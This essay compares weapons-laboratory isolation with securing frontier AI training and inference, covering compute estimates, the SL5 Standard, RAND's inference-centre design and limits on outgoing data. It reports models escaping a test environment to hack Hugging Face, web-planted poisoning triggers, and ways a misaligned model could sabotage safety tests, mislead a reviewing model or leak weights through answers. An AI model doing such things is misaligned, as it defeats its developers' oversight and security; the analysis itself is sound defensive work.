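Running a finished AI model in isolation is similar to what the weapons laboratories already do, but training a new one is much less similar. AI researchers change their software more often than weapons programmers do, they train on data that strangers wrote, and their employers have to sell the resulting model. The largest training runs also need more computing power than a classified supercomputer could supply in a reasonable time.

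### Training a frontier model on El Capitan

El Capitan, the classified supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), gives a sense of the difference in scale. Lockwood's *El Capitan* counts 44,544 AMD accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculating. LLNL listed 44,412 during testing, and the node count in LLNL's *El Capitan* now implies about 45,700.

Each accelerator can do at most 980.6 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a format that AI developers commonly use for training, according to AMD. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If El Capitan managed 35 per cent, its daily output would be:

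44,544 × 980.6 trillion × 0.35 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. El Capitan could do that in 15 days. A run 25 times as large would take it more than a year.

| Assumption | Run of 2 × 10²⁵ | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16-bit arithmetic, 35% of peak | 15 days | 379 days |
| 16-bit arithmetic, 20% of peak | 26 days | 662 days |
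| 8-bit arithmetic, 35% of peak | 8 days | 189 days |

The table includes an 8-bit row because AMD rates the chip as twice as fast in that format, which developers increasingly use. The 20 per cent row may be closer to what the laboratories would get at first, because they had trouble with their own AI training jobs on these chips. Any of these runs would also take the whole machine away from weapons scientists.

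TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranks El Capitan second in the world, behind China's LineShine, on a test that uses high-precision arithmetic. But AI companies now build much larger systems. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, more than 30 times as much. According to Science & Technology Review, Livermore rebuilt its power supply to provide 85 megawatts, enough for a second machine of El Capitan's class, but that is still less than a tenth of the figure for Colossus 2.

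Size makes isolation harder because more parts fail, and somebody has to go in to replace them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the standards agency NIST, reports that hardware in the densest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Staff also have to account for any drives that have held model weights.

### People and software

The number of people is less of an obstacle. The classified network at Los Alamos had about 3,800 users in 2009, and frontier developers also employ thousands of people. But the laboratories hired over decades, and their recruits understood that they would need clearances. An AI company would have to vet people who had already joined under different terms, and some would fail or leave.

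Software is a bigger difference. Weapons codes last for decades, and their programmers can prepare for a new machine years before it arrives, so they can plan the work around slow transfers across the security boundary. Livermore's teams prepared for El Capitan partly with RAJA, a software layer that lets a code run on different processors without extensive rewriting. Rob Rieben, who leads Livermore's MARBL code, told Science & Technology Review that moving it first to graphics processors and then to El Capitan was "a big development effort".

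AI researchers have much less warning of what they will need. Guo and Tomlinson list a large collection of libraries for building, training and serving models, with many of the libraries maintained by outside programmers. The laboratories had some of this trouble when they trained a shared model and struggled to keep a working version of the training software.

Fast change also makes approval harder, because the process relies on a written security plan. Guo and Tomlinson point out that traditional audits rely on snapshots, whereas an AI data centre needs automatic, continuous records because its models and data keep changing. A company could approve the stable parts, such as the building and the network, and let researchers change the programs inside them. It would then depend heavily on the stable parts to contain those programs.

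### Bringing in data

A frontier developer needs far more outside material than weapons scientists do, including text, code, images and video. Transferring it may be the easy part. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens of text would take up about 60 terabytes. Livermore's tape service, which moves three terabytes per four-hour load, could transfer that much in a little over three days.

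Checking the data is much harder. An attacker can plant text on the public web that trains a model to misbehave when a particular phrase appears in its input. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of rules for protecting frontier models, would require all outside data to stay in a physically separate staging area until software had screened it. People would then review what the software flagged. If it flagged one token in a thousand from a dataset of 15 trillion, they would have 15 billion tokens to read. At 300 a minute, that would take more than 400 people a year.

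The draft sensibly lets a company review only a sample, but it also concedes that the best screening available can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. An air gap doesn't help with this. The laboratories face a similar problem with open-source software, though they import far less of it than a frontier developer imports data. Some later stages of AI training need less outside data because the model trains on tasks the developer has generated, so the problem may become smaller.

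### Getting the product out

A weapons code can stay on a classified network indefinitely because most of its users can read its results there, whereas a commercial model has to serve millions of members of the public.

The developer could carry its weights from an isolated training site to an equally secure one that serves customers, much as OpenAI carried a model to Los Alamos, and nobody would need to review the weights for secrets. The danger begins when customers connect to the second site. Guo and Tomlinson single out the part of an AI data centre that handles outside requests as much more exposed than its equivalent on a scientific supercomputer. Researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries, according to AI Frontiers.

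The SL5 Standard is meant mainly for models that developers use themselves, rather than models they sell. Its primary use case is a company close to fully automating its own AI research. At that point, the model might be worth more for developing its successors than for serving the public. The company could then keep its best model inside and sell a weaker one, which would make it much more like a weapons laboratory. But this is a forecast about where the money will come from, and a company that needs its best model to attract customers this year can't plan on it.

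### An isolated data centre for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a type of data center for running models that are already trained. RAND intends it to reach Security Level 5, the highest level on RAND's scale. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, the one-way links also used at the laboratories.

RAND's design also uses formal methods, which means proving mathematically that a component does what its specification says. A proof can cover every case the specification allows, including cases nobody tested, but it won't catch a mistake in the specification itself. Proofs are laborious, so they suit small components with few features, and RAND's design keeps features to a minimum.

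One-way links don't solve the whole problem, because a useful model has to receive questions and send back answers. Questions could arrive through one diode and answers could leave through another. An attacker couldn't send commands back through the outgoing diode, but pieces of the model's weights could still leave through it disguised as answers. The designers therefore also have to control what data is sent through that link and how much.

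*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), whose co-author Comer works at RAND, came to similar conclusions in March. Comer and Young began with the losses an AI data centre must avoid and removed every step and feature it could do without. This left a special-purpose site with fixed software, no networking, restricted physical deliveries and very few people. Its users would have to tolerate delays and interruptions. Comer and Young think that adding controls to a general-purpose system, which is roughly what the laboratories do with a machine like El Capitan, has "limited upside". If they are right, an AI company shouldn't copy the laboratories too closely.

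A design like this works for inference, running a finished model, because so little has to change. Engineers bring the weights in once. They can test the software thoroughly and freeze it, and then most of the staff can leave. If one server fails, the others can keep answering questions until a technician replaces it, even if that takes a week. A user's question and the model's answer contain far less data than the weights, so the links can be slow.

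Training research meets almost none of these conditions. A researcher may change the program several times a day and often needs to inspect a half-trained model to find out what went wrong. Thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that a single failed node can halt the run. Engineers then want the error logs quickly, and perhaps help from the manufacturer.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also says builders could start today with proven technology, but its next recommended step is detailed design and prototyping, so the claim still needs to be demonstrated in a working building.

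### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard is meant to cover training as well. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 in March 2026. The draft acknowledges contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but says this doesn't imply their endorsement. It deals mainly with things a company must start years ahead, such as buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker willing to spend up to $1 billion, well above the $600 million that Axios reports El Capitan cost.

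The outer layer looks much like a laboratory's classified network. It has no outside connections, but encrypted links can join several sites. Inside it are "Weight Enclaves", smaller isolated networks that hold the most valuable models. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run in the enclaves, and nobody can write and run programs there interactively. Researchers, or AI models doing research, can try out less thoroughly checked code on the wider network, in confined environments with few privileges.

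The draft's most useful departure from laboratory practice is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the company wants stealing them to take at least a year, the limit would be about 32 kilobytes a second. At four bytes a token, that allows nearly 8,000 tokens a second, or 50 each for about 160 people or programs. This would be enough for a small research group but not for a public chatbot.

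This protection works even if nobody notices the theft. It also works when files are mislabelled, a weakness that Wen Ho Lee exploited. But the weights must be much larger than the outputs people need. A thief who could compress the weights, or who wanted only part of them, would finish sooner. The laboratories can't protect their own secrets this way because a page of weapons data is small.

The limit would also make it very hard to train one model at several sites. The weapons laboratories train their shared model by sending weights over encrypted links after each round. Under the SL5 Standard, transfers of that size between enclaves would have to go by encrypted disk. The draft suggests that some training might work with one exchange a day but calls the idea speculative. It also leaves open whether long-distance links, which the laboratories already rely on, can withstand attack by a capable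 state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in a row.

The draft's hardware requirements go beyond what the laboratories are known to require. It calls for accelerators that protect the weights even from the host computer and that detect physical tampering. Current commercial chips don't fully do this, and manufacturers need years to add such features.

The rules on people are harder to reconcile with a relaxed research culture. The network can have an access site in San Francisco, which partly answers Dean Ball's point that engineers won't move to rural North Dakota. But everyone who enters such a site needs either the highest of five levels of company vetting or a constant escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. If much of a company's research took place on this network, hundreds of people might need that vetting or an escort.

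A federal official approves a laboratory's computers, but the company's own security chief would certify the site. The draft lists as open questions whether self-certification means much and whether a company can vet people well enough without government help.

### When the insider is an AI system

The laboratories wrote their rules for people: a spy may be deterred by the threat of prison, and a careless employee by the threat of losing a clearance. Weapons codes don't need to be deterred or watched for disloyalty, because they only calculate what their users tell them to. An advanced AI model can write programs, look for weaknesses and pursue a goal over many steps, and any action it took without its operators' authorisation would start inside the air gap.

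In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A later update raised the number of affected services to four. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes security specialists who want such tests run behind a true air gap. Some of them work for companies that sell security services, but the incident supports their point, because the models got out through a path that network restrictions had left open.

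A physical air gap would probably have kept the models off other companies' computers, but it wouldn't have stopped them from damaging things inside the isolated network. People also still want to take files out of isolated research. A model could put a hidden fault in a program that an engineer later carries to another network, or spoil the experiments meant to test its safety. Weapons scientists already worry about small, deliberate errors in calculations they can't check, and an AI company would have to consider that its own model might have introduced such errors.

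The SL5 Standard describes misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as a distinct form of insider threat. Version 0.1 has no measures specifically for it, though the task force says defences against states overlap substantially with defences against misaligned AI. The limit on outgoing data, for example, works the same way whoever is copying the weights. The ban on unsigned code in the enclaves should help too.

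Other defences carry over badly. A company can't use a background check to vet a model. The two-person rule still works if two people understand what they are approving, but a model may write code much faster than they can read it. If the company uses a second model to review the code, the first may be able to mislead it. Los Alamos couldn't keep up with its monitoring alerts in 1993, and a company with thousands of AI agents could generate far more.

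The research areas outside the enclaves may be the hardest to supervise because the draft deliberately allows more freedom there, though an air gap would still separate them from the internet. A cautious company could also have its strongest model propose experiments and a weaker one carry them out. The draft mentions this arrangement as a way to save bandwidth, but it would also give the strongest model less direct control.

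### How much to isolate

People who accept that the weights need protection still disagree about how much of the company should go behind the air gap.

The argument for isolating all frontier research is that a rival with enough chips could use stolen training methods to build a similar model without the original weights. RAND identifies 44 routes of attack in its work on protecting such insights, and an air gap around the weights alone would leave many of them open. AI Frontiers describes what a fully isolated national project might involve, including sealed buildings, armed guards and research divided so that few people could enter more than one area.

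But an air gap protects methods least well, because people remember them and rivals discover some of them independently. The laboratories isolated whole research programmes, yet Lee still copied files onto tapes and Quintana still took files home on a thumb drive. Full isolation would make some thefts harder, but it would put every researcher through a process suited mainly to protecting files.

Sella Nevo's more limited approach is to isolate the weights, taking advantage of their size. Nobody can memorise them, and a limit on outgoing data can stop even a well-placed employee from sending them out quickly. Most staff don't need direct access to the weights, so product, sales and much of the engineering could carry on as before.

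Some of the most important researchers do need access to the weights, including those who train a model and those who study its internal workings to find out whether it is safe. They would bear most of the delay. The methods would also need separate protection, and the SL5 Standard accordingly isolates research as well as weights. A company that followed it would therefore be isolating considerably more than Nevo's small groups.

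The main argument against isolation is that it may slow a company down and let a faster one overtake it. The weapons laboratories developed code slowly, which gives this argument some support, though secrecy caused only part of the delay. A developer that fell behind could lose its customers and its best researchers, and a less careful rival might then build the most capable model.

Speed is worth less if a rival can steal the result. If a developer is six months ahead and isolation slows its work by 20 per cent, it loses 2.4 months of its lead over a year. A theft would erase all six months. On these invented figures, isolation is worthwhile only if it cuts the year's chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points. For a developer two years ahead, a cut of more than 10 points would be enough. The calculation leaves out what else a thief might do with the model, which could matter far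 more than the lead.

A company may not have to choose yet between security and convenience. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level (SL5), and the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach it within months of deciding to. Developers would build the secure sites now and accept the daily inconvenience only once their models justified it. In a correction to its article, AI Frontiers said that a national AI project would need SL5 only if it were important enough to attract top-priority attacks by states.

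The precedent is weakest for the switch to Security Level 5 (SL5). The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months for the switch, but a recruit at a weapons laboratory can wait longer than that for a clearance. It also warns that developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless they change course. Some are still far from SL5. In a talk called *Security*, the task force's director said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own laptops.

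A company can leave buildings and chips unused until it needs them, but its staff have to practise working in isolation beforehand. According to MATS, a research training programme, the SL5 team is now prototyping mock data centres with frontier developers. A useful trial would put a real research team inside one for a few months and record how long it took to fix a broken training run and how often people were tempted to get round the rules.
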